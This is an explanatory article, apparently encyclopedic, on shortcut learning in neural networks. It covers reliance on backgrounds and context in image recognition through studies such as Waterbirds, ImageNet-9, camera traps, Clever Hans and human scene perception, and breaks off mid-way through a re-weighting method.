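# Shortcut learning and reliance on contextual cues in neural networks

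## What shortcuts, contextual cues and clutter are

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network, a program that learns a task from labelled examples, relies on something other than what the task is about. In the usual example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image classifier, which labels a picture and gives a confidence for each label. For cows on an Alpine pasture, it gave "cow" at 0.99, alongside "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third picture, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow".

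The same paper also measures the effect on a larger set of pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists fix at one spot in the wild. A classifier trained on pictures from some locations mislabelled 19.06% of the test pictures from those locations and 41.04% of those from new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal more than halved both error rates, but the rate at the new locations was still over twice the rate at the familiar ones. Some of the extra errors therefore came from what remained in the crop, presumably the lighting and the strips of ground around the animal. A difference like this between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on is called a *distribution shift*.

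In the cow pictures, the cow is the *target signal*, the part or property of the input that the task is about. The grass is a *contextual cue*, which lies outside the target signal but helps to predict the label because people mostly photograph cows in fields. The link between grass and "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. A network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when the spurious correlation doesn't hold.

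Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call a correlation spurious if it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the task. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the grass is a spurious cue if the task is to identify the animal. If the task is to identify the habitat, the grass is the target signal and the cow is only a hint. They also separate correlations that exist in the world (cows do live on grass) from those that arise in collecting the data, as when only one class of picture carries a photographer's signature. Researchers disagree about whether reliance on such cues is a defect in the network, a sensible use of evidence or a fault of the data and tests, and part of that disagreement is about who decides what the task was.

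### Right answers and right reasons

We can write an input as a pair x = (o, c), where o is the object part and c is the context part. A rule that uses only the target signal gives the same answer for (o, c) and (o, c′), for any context c′, while a rule that uses only context gives the same answer for (o, c) and (o′, c), for any object o′.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made this split in photographs. They took pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, cut out the objects and filled in the holes. With the objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points from its level on the original photographs. With the backgrounds alone, six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, while random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The 13.3% is a *blind baseline*, the score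 a model gets without the input it is supposed to need. So these networks got most of their accuracy from o and some from c.

The two parts can also be features of a text rather than regions of a picture. In one example from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The meaning of the two sentences is o. The word "never" can serve as c, because the crowd workers who wrote the training examples tended to put words like it into the contradictions.

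An answer can be right or wrong, and it can rest on o or on c, which gives four combinations.

| | The answer rests on the object (o) | The answer rests on the context (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A cow on a beach gets "cow" because of its shape | A cow on grass gets "cow" because of the grass |
| Wrong answer | A bison gets "cow" because the animals look alike | An empty pasture gets "cow" because of the grass |

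*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that might label a lush hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep". A test picture like this, which shows the context but not the target, is called a *target-absent control*, and testers use it to count false alarms.

Accuracy is the total of the top row, so it doesn't show how the correct answers are divided between the columns. If there are two labels, and the background agrees with the correct one in a share p of the test pictures, a rule that uses only c has accuracy p. A rule that uses only o, and misjudges the animal at a rate e regardless of background, has accuracy 1 − e. With p = 0.95 and e = 0.05, both rules score 95%, and measuring accuracy on more pictures of the same kind won't distinguish them. If the test set is changed so that p = 0.5, the first rule drops to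 50% while the second stays at 95%.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. To demonstrate this, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the positions no longer matched the labels, so it had learned position.

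### Clever Hans

The problem is older than neural networks. In 1904, people in Berlin were arguing about Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him to count, read and calculate. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was absent, so simple fraud seemed unlikely.

That September a commission of thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse. Their report, which Pfungst (1911) reprints in *Clever Hans*, addresses the narrow question of whether the questioner helped Hans on purpose. Different members watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each hand, and saw no signals. They ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar. Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, which the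 commission had never claimed.

The commission's observers missed a head movement because it was so slight, and the commission also gave little weight to a result it already had. In five trials, one man gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the answer. Stumpf suggested in his abstract of the records that a misunderstood instruction might explain the errors, and the commission still published its statement.

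Oskar Pfungst, a colleague of Stumpf's, ran the decisive experiments that autumn. He blocked the signal that the commission had tried to spot. When he showed Hans cards with numerals on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials in which only Hans could see it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

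To test whether Hans relied on seeing the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted these doubtful trials as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans could answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner, and so could have mistaken the effect of a partly removed cue for ability.

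Pfungst eventually found the signal. Hans began to tap when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head gave a tiny upward jerk at the expected number. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

In the notation above, the card or the sum is o and the questioner is c. Pfungst held o fixed and changed c. A horse that could do arithmetic would have kept giving the same answers. Removing the cue showed that Hans depended on it, and making it indicate a wrong answer showed that his answer followed it. Later tests of neural networks also change the cue while keeping the task the same. Steinmann and colleagues treat "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for using a shortcut.

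### Four kinds of clutter

*Clutter* is the non-target objects and detail in a scene. Researchers can measure it by the number, variety or density of these elements. A *distractor* is a single non-target item added to an input.

The effect of clutter depends on how it relates to the target, and probabilities describe most of that relation. Let P(y) be how often a label y is correct overall, and P(y | c) how often it is correct when clutter c is present.

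- Congruent clutter, such as a fence and a water trough around a cow, makes the right label more likely: P(y | c) > P(y).
- Incongruent clutter, such as parasols and surfboards, makes it less likely: P(y | c) < P(y).
- Unrelated clutter, perhaps a plastic bag, turns up beside anything and leaves the probability where it was. Enough of it can still cover the target.
- Confusable clutter resembles the target in looks or meaning. With a brown horse in the picture, the network may take a piece of c for o.

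The fourth kind overlaps with the others. For example, a horse in a pasture is both congruent with a cow and confusable with one, so it can raise the "cow" score in two ways, whether or not the image contains a cow.

Much of the recent evidence on clutter comes from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and either answer in text or match the images with the text. Testers can ask many of these models about a particular object in a crowded picture, using ordinary language.

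Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, using photographs in which they had replaced one object with another that suited the scene well, moderately or badly. Several VLMs had to name the object in a marked region. Accuracy was about 0.8 for the original object, 0.5 for a replacement that suited the scene and 0.4 for the rest. Covering the surroundings with heavy visual noise helped most when the object did not belong there, so incongruent context had lowered accuracy. When moderate noise covered the object itself, accuracy fell to about 0.5 on the originals and nearly zero on the replacements. That pattern would fit models that name whatever usually appears in such a place. If so, many of the remaining correct answers belong in the top right cell of the table above.

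Leading VLMs of the time also struggled to recognise objects in incongruent settings on *ORIC* (2025), a benchmark built around such settings. But congruence is a matter of degree. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds that were less and less related to them, all 35 models they tested lost accuracy, by about 9 to 19 points from the most closely related pairings to the least. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the objects became less related to the background.

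*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested clutter that has no bearing on the question by adding whole distractor images to questions about a single target image. Three open VLMs lost accuracy even when they correctly identified which image the question was about, so the rest of the input can still affect a model's answer after it has found the target.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested a robot with clutter close to the confusable kind. One target sat on a table with 1, 4 or 7 distractors, all from the eight categories in the robot's training, so an instruction could have named any of them. In a target-absent control, the instruction named an object that was not on the table, and the robot succeeded only if it picked up nothing.

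### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Cues occur together in unknown proportions in natural photographs, so researchers often build datasets in which they control the proportions. The best-known example is Waterbirds, by Sagawa and colleagues. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same data, calls the two matching pairings the majority groups and the two mismatched ones the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

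To see how such proportions affect an average, suppose a network takes a test with 1,000 birds of each type, mixed 95 to 5 as in training.

| Group | Pictures | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,898 | 94.9% |

Average accuracy is 1,898 / 2,000, or 94.9%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of label and context where the model does worst, which here is waterbirds on land, at 40%. This group barely lowers the average because it makes up only 2.5% of the test. If the network got every one of these images wrong, the average would still be 93.9%. Weighting the four groups equally gives an average of 76%, so an average accuracy means little without the weights used to compute it.

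The real dataset behaves in much the same way. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, by the standard method of minimising average error. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Their test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups contain enough pictures to measure. They weight the average by each group's share of the training data. The gap did not appear in the training scores, because the network classified every training picture correctly.

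Comparing scores within one bird type gives better evidence of reliance on the background than a low score on one group, which could also mean that those birds are hard to recognise. In the invented table, the score for waterbirds drops from 96% to 40% when only the background changes. Pfungst's experiment made the same kind of comparison, with the questioner as the suspected cue. The comparison requires a record of the background in every picture, so someone must already have suspected that the background mattered.

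## The view that reliance on context is a defect

People who call reliance on context a defect worry that a network can pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for smell.

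Their medical example is more worrying. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was there. That gave reasonably good predictions at the original hospitals without the network having learned much about pneumonia, so its score there was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

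### From useless rules to the intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues start with every possible rule for turning an input into an answer, and narrow the set in three steps. They first discard the rules that do not fit the training data. They then discard those that fail on new *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) data, which come from the same generating process as the training data and are sampled in the same way. Such data usually come from splitting one collection at random. Finally, they test the remaining rules on *out-of-distribution* (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training data, and call the ones that fail shortcuts.

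The table applies this to their task of telling stars from moons.

| Rule | Training pictures | New i.i.d. pictures | O.o.d. pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless: answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted: memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut: go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended: go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

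The last two rows differ only in the last column, so Geirhos and colleagues argue that only tests under distribution shift can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. But one such test exposes only the shortcuts that fail under its particular shift. If the size of the shapes is randomised, a network that counts white pixels fails, but a network that relies on position would still pass. A good score on one out-of-distribution test is therefore weaker evidence for the intended solution than a bad score is against it.

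They also ask that an o.o.d. test have a well-defined right answer (white noise has none) and be difficult for most current models. The last condition is about where to direct limited effort, and it requires the tests to change as the models do.

On this account, a network that has learned a shortcut can still generalise, but in ways nobody intended. For example, standard image networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, presumably because they have learned to detect curves or strings instead of guitars.

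### What the charge is

The view that reliance on context is a defect rests on a factual claim and a normative one. The factual claim is that changing the context c alone changes the network's answer. The normative claim is that the people who set the task wanted an answer that depends only on the object o. If both are true, the network has learned a different task from the intended one, perhaps something like "name what usually appears in such a place". Its test score may accurately measure performance on that other task, but it overstates performance on the intended task by the difference between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on data where the context no longer helps.

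Experiments can show that a network relies on context, but not that this reliance is a defect. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. Whether the reliance counts as a defect is therefore relative to what people intended the network to learn, unless that intention is obvious. People who hold the view tend to argue from tasks where it is fairly obvious, such as naming the animal in a picture.

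Geirhos and colleagues also want to change the burden of proof. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. They adapt this to machine learning, arguing that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. This is a sensible rule for what to believe before testing, but it is not evidence that a given network uses a shortcut.

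### Animals at new camera locations

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 camera-trap pictures of 15 classes of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at those locations and on pictures from nine locations not used in training. All the cameras were in one region, so the species stayed the same while the surroundings changed.

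They ran several checks on why the error rate more than doubled at the new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably did not explain the increase. Using more training pictures per location hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped pictures of animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. They estimated that the classifier needed about 500 training examples of a class to reach a given error rate at familiar locations and 10,000 to reach it at new ones, though these estimates came from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

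The error rates on the cropped images were 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping halved the gap between the two rates, from 22 percentage points to 11, but slightly increased their ratio. Because cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which probably lowers both error rates, the reduction in the gap is not a clean measure of how much of the loss was due to the background.

Detecting the animals was less of a problem than classifying them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. The detectors' mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed animals and false boxes, fell only from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a remedy that fits this pattern. They suggested using a general animal detector everywhere and training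 a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of local pictures.

Later work has confirmed the drop but made its cause less clear. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, made new camera locations a standard test. It lists lighting, colour, camera angle, vegetation and the frequency of each animal among the things that change with the background. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) nevertheless attributes the original drop largely to the repeated backgrounds, but the cropping result doesn't support so strong a claim.

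The size of the drop varies too. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on American pictures that reached 81.8% accuracy on Canadian ones, and a study in Gabon that reported 90% at 227 camera stations not used in training. It still predicts that almost any model will lose some accuracy at a new site.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) disputes the normative half of this view. It argues that ecologists don't need generalisation across locations in practice, and proposes building the evaluation around long-term deployment instead. If the cameras never move, the background is a less dangerous cue, but it still isn't a safe one. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the pictures at a single date made the task harder, as the vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. Their same-location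 score is therefore probably too high even for a fixed camera.

### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) changed the context by adding a single object. They tested detectors that label each object in a scene and draw a box around it. The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room.

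One of the best detectors of the time often missed the elephant, and at one position it labelled it "chair". More importantly, its detections of other objects also changed. At some positions of the elephant it no longer detected a cup and a book, and at another it relabelled a chair as a couch.

To find out how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes from before the paste, and counted the position as affected if the average overlap of matching boxes fell below 0.5. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected, including many where the pasted object hid something. Among positions where it covered none of the original detections, 4.5% were affected.

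They suspected that detectors mix features of an object with features of whatever is near it, and they showed this in a picture of a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled "zebra":

- Blacking out everything outside the detector's box left the label at "zebra".
- Blacking out everything inside the box except the cat as well changed it to "cat".
- Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog".

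The cat's own pixels never changed, so this picture illustrates the factual part of the criticism. The normative part is harder to support with these experiments. Missing a cup when an elephant is added does not help a detector on ordinary pictures, so that failure need not come from a shortcut that had raised its score. It could be a side effect of how detectors work. For example, most of them delete boxes that overlap with a more confident box, so hiding one object can bring back a box that the detector would otherwise have deleted.

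Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two further doubts about their own experiment: the pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, and elephants rarely appear in living rooms. They partly addressed the second by copying objects within the same picture, which still caused errors. The network labeled a cow's foot near a television a "remote", a mistake that does look like a result of learned context.

The concern about edges applies to some models. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects back onto their own photographs, so that only the pasting could affect the results. On one set of 800 pictures, this changed the number of correct answers by more than eight for 6 of 20 classifiers. Bersch and colleagues, however, found that accuracy still fell on less related backgrounds after they controlled statistically for abrupt edges. Both studies tested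 classifiers rather than detectors, so they don't show how much of Rosenfeld's 4.5% came from the edges.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) designed a test that includes a control for the effects of pasting objects onto backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes.

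| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from another picture of its class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% |

They also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

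The 87.5% is the share of objects with at least one harmful background, which doesn't tell us how often a user would come across one. A long search will turn up even rare failures. If each of 400 backgrounds had an independent 0.5% chance of fooling the network on a given object, about 87% of objects would have at least one that did.

Li's experiment is closer to that second question. He paired each of eight object types with one background type, choosing the set of pairings that was hardest for one group of classifiers, and tested other classifiers on new photographs of those pairings. Their average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings. Backgrounds that are hard for some models therefore tend to be somewhat hard for others, though most of the difference came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

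Xiao and colleagues also reported that a network trained on the smaller original set needed the background to classify about 35% of test pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network got the original right but failed when the object had a random background. Some of those failures must come from the pasting or from a misleading new background, so 35% is probably an overestimate.

Reliance on backgrounds also varied with training. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 6.0 points between same-class and random backgrounds, compared with 14.3 for the one in the table. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more data explained much of this difference. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, added noise to either the foreground or the background and found models more sensitive to the foreground on average,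 with some striking exceptions. Researchers still use ImageNet-9, and in *LeVLJEPA* (2026) three newer image encoders lost 11 to 12 points between same-class and random backgrounds.

### Information in the background and use of the background

The 43.6% accuracy on backgrounds alone shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, but a sceptic can deny that it shows any reliance on them. A network given only a background may use it, yet still ignore the background whenever the object is visible. The objection is even stronger against another of Xiao and colleagues' results, in which networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50%, because those networks had nothing else to learn from.

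Part of the background-only score may not come from the background. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds, and so unable to learn about scenery, still scored about 23% on background-only pictures. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the removed box, which provides some information about the object.

The objection is right about background-only scores, but it does not explain the difference between the same-class and random-background conditions. Both conditions show the same objects in full and involve the same cutting and pasting. They differ in whether the new background comes from the object's own class or from a random class. Accuracy fell from 89.9% with same-class backgrounds to 75.6% with random ones, so the background affected the network's answers even when the object was visible. If anything, this drop understates the effect, because the random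 class is sometimes the object's own.

A comparison by Xiao and colleagues indicates that random backgrounds lower a network's accuracy because it has learned to associate backgrounds with labels, not because objects are harder to pick out against them. They trained one network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background was no help in training, and it scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones. A network trained on the corresponding original photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6% on the same two tests.

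The result for objects on black suggests how the 14.3 points divide. Replacing a same-class background with black lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, which looks like the loss of a helpful cue. Replacing black with a random background lowered it by another 8.5, which looks like the effect of a misleading cue. The split is rough because a black background is unusual, and separating the information available to a network from the information it uses generally takes more controls than these. But the split is relevant to whether reliance on context is a defect, because the network gave weight to the background even when the object alone would have been enough for a correct answer. Xiao and colleagues allow that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

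## The view that context is evidence a recogniser should use

Objects in ordinary scenes are often blurred, distorted, small, partly hidden or in view for only a moment, and their surroundings are then some of the best evidence of what they are. Defenders of using context argue that a recogniser, human or machine, should use all relevant evidence, including the grass around a possible cow. Much of the support for this view comes from experiments in which context both helped and misled people, as it does machines.

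### What people see in a glimpse

In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed 64 students line drawings of scenes, such as a kitchen, each followed by a drawing of an object to identify. A teaching sheet from ShortCutsTV (2017) gives his results. The students identified 83% of objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf, and 63% of objects shown without a scene. After an unsuitable scene, they identified 49% of objects such as a drum, but only 40% of objects that resembled something the scene might contain, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf. The kitchen made the loaf easier to identify and the mailbox harder, probably because it led students to expect a loaf in both cases.

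Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed the object and the scene together. Their 96 students read the name of an object, saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, which is too short for a second look, and then saw a dot where one of the objects had been. They had to say whether that object was the one named. In many of the drawings, the object broke one or more of five regularities:

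- Support: a fire hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition: the building behind the hydrant shows through it.
- Probability: the hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is larger than a building.

The students missed 24.9% of the named objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke a regularity. Interposition was the only regularity whose violation did not raise the miss rate. A hydrant on a mailbox was at least as hard to detect as one in a kitchen, so people use more than the general type of place to detect objects. When one object broke a regularity, the students were no worse at detecting the normal objects around it.

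Psychologists have disagreed about whether the scene changed what the students saw or only what they were willing to guess. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains the main criticism, which Hollingworth and Henderson made in 1998. When the named object was absent, the students wrongly said "yes" more often if the object would have suited the scene. Biederman and colleagues averaged these false alarms over suitable and unsuitable objects, which made the students look better at detecting suitable objects than they were. Hollingworth and Henderson found an advantage for suitable objects when they averaged the false alarms this way, but not when they kept those for suitable and unsuitable objects separate.

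Davenport and Mary Potter responded in 2004 with a task in which people named objects themselves instead of confirming a name they were given. Twelve people saw 28 colour photographs for 80 milliseconds each and typed the name of the main object. They named 82% of objects on a suitable background and 68% on an unsuitable one, such as a sofa on an African plain. They typed an object that belonged in the background in only 1 of 168 trials with an unsuitable background, which suggests they were not simply guessing from it. Objects also affected how well people named backgrounds, with 70% named when the object in front was suitable and 54% when it was not.

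People named 91% of the same objects on plain white, more than on a suitable background, which fits the view less well. Davenport suggests that an isolated object is easier to recognise because its outline is clear. This might also explain why Palmer's results differed, since his students never had to pick the object out of the scene. A suitable scene can provide evidence about an object and still make it harder to separate from its surroundings.

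The evidence can also come from other objects in the scene. Davenport (2007) found that people reported related objects more accurately than unrelated ones, whether or not the objects suited the background. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when they were in their proper relative positions.

The dispute about guessing matters less for the view that context is evidence than it does for psychologists. Someone who glimpses a long, low shape in a living room and guesses "sofa" is using the room as evidence. The guess will usually be right, though occasionally the shape will be something else.

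### How the odds multiply

Suppose a photograph shows either a cow or a camel. As before, o is the object part of the picture and c the context. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a cow after seeing both parts are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more often cows than camels come with that combination of o and c:

P(cow | o, c) / P(camel | o, c) = [P(cow) / P(camel)] × [P(o, c | cow) / P(o, c | camel)]

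Now assume that o and c are independent given the class. Among pictures of cows, the background then tells us nothing about how cow-like the shape looks, and the same is true among pictures of camels. The last ratio then splits into two:

P(o, c | cow) / P(o, c | camel) = [P(o | cow) / P(o | camel)] × [P(c | cow) / P(c | camel)]

If cows and camels are equally common, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the odds from the shape and the background multiply. Suppose a blurred shape like this is four times as common in pictures of cows as in pictures of camels, grass is nine times as common with cows, and sand is nine times as common with camels.

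| Picture | Shape | Background | Combined odds of a cow | Probability of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cow on grass | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Blurred cow on sand | 4 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Clear cow on sand | 99 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

The same rule makes the first answer more certain and the second one wrong. It always picks the more probable animal given everything in the picture, so no other rule would make fewer errors on average, as long as the frequencies from training still hold.

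Suppose that every picture is blurred, the shape favours the correct animal in 80% of them, and the background matches the animal in 90%. Using shape alone gives 80% accuracy. The combined rule gets 90%, because it follows the background whenever the two disagree, since odds of 9 to 1 outweigh odds of 4 to 1. It gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the background, and the shape affects only its confidence. The best possible rule can therefore be a shortcut in the sense defined earlier. In a setting where the background matches the animal in fewer than 80% of pictures, using shape alone would be more accurate.

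The derivation assumes that contextual cues are independent, but a fence, a trough and a barn tend to occur together, so a rule that counts each as separate evidence becomes too confident. It also defines "optimal" as making the fewest errors, with every error counted equally. Biederman and colleagues note that, when people interpret photographs, a miss is often worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm usually gets a second look and a miss may not. A rule that treats unusual settings as evidence against an object concentrates its misses in those settings. If those misses do the most harm, a rule that makes more errors overall could be better.

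### People and a network in the same rooms

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tested whether a network gains and loses from context as people do. They used a simulator of furnished flats to make 15,773 images of 36 kinds of household object, under six conditions:

- The object was in its usual place.
- Grey or random noise replaced everything around it.
- It floated 25 centimetres above its usual position.
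- It rested somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom.
- It hung in the air somewhere unlikely, such as in front of a window.
- It was in its usual place but two, three or four times its usual size.

About 400 people recruited online saw a box marking the object's position, then the image for 200 milliseconds, and typed a word for the object. The network, CRTNet, was trained on ordinary photographs. It processes a close crop of the object and the whole image separately, and makes one prediction from the crop and another from both. It also estimates the crop's reliability as a number p between 0 and 1. Its final answer is p times the first prediction plus (1 − p) times the second, so when p is high, the answer depends mostly on the crop.

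Normal surroundings helped people recognise objects, especially small ones. People were less accurate when an object floated, appeared in an unlikely place or was the wrong size. They were much less accurate with small objects that were floating and out of place than with small objects that had no surroundings. Enlarging an object also lowered accuracy, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

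The network showed the same general pattern. Normal surroundings raised its accuracy by 4%, and every violation lowered it. It was less accurate than people overall, particularly on small objects, where every violation made it less accurate than it was with no surroundings. This was so even though the test format favoured the network, which chose from a fixed set of labels while people could type any word. But people had a lifetime of experience with such objects, and Bomatter and colleagues doubt that a completely fair comparison is possible.

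They also report a correlation of 0.89 between human and network accuracy across the conditions, with small and large objects counted separately. A version of the network that answered from the crop alone had the same correlation, so much of the agreement may come from object size or from what the crop shows, rather than from human-like use of context. The full network did better than this version in normal surroundings but was slightly more vulnerable to some of the violations, which is the trade-off that the odds rule predicts.

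A second test used real photographs, some with the object pasted into another scene. The table gives the percentage of the smallest and largest objects that people and CRTNet named correctly.

| Surroundings | People, smallest | CRTNet, smallest | People, largest | CRTNet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 56.0 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 92.9 |
| Minimal context | 10.1 | 17.4 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
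| Pasted into a congruent scene | 18.8 | 43.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| Pasted into an incongruent scene | 5.9 | 10.6 | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Compared with minimal context, the original surroundings raised people's scores by 46 points for the smallest objects and 11 for the largest, and the network's by 33 and 10. Both gained most when the object itself provided the least evidence, as the odds rule predicts. In these pictures at least, incongruent surroundings misled the network about as much as they misled people, lowering people's scores for the largest objects by 18 points and the network's by 17.

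CRTNet was more accurate than people in every comparison except the one with the smallest objects in their original photographs. But it was built to balance the object against its surroundings, so its results show what a network can do with context, but not whether an ordinary classifier strikes a similar balance.

### Re-weighting the cue in each new setting

The odds rule fails when the frequencies change. One remedy is to ignore any cue that indicates different things in different settings, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes keeping such cues and relearning what they indicate in each new setting. A cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, if the recogniser can correct for the reversal.

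This is hard to find out without labels. The paper's method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses one cue to learn about another. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 80% of the time in every region, and a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand is used in a region where the backgrounds are reversed. Many pictures from that region are available, but none are labelled.

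1. It labels every picture by shape alone. About 20% of these *pseudo-labels* are wrong.
2. It counts how often each background comes with each pseudo-label. If 90% of the animals on sand are really cows, the share with the pseudo-label "cow" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
3. It corrects for the errors in the pseudo-labels. If ε₁ is their accuracy on cows and ε₀ their accuracy on camels, the true share is (0.74 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). Here that is 0.54 / 0.6, or 0.9.
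4. It combines this with the shape. Sand now favours "cow" by 9 to 1, so the blurred cow on sand goes from 4 to 9 to 36 to 1.

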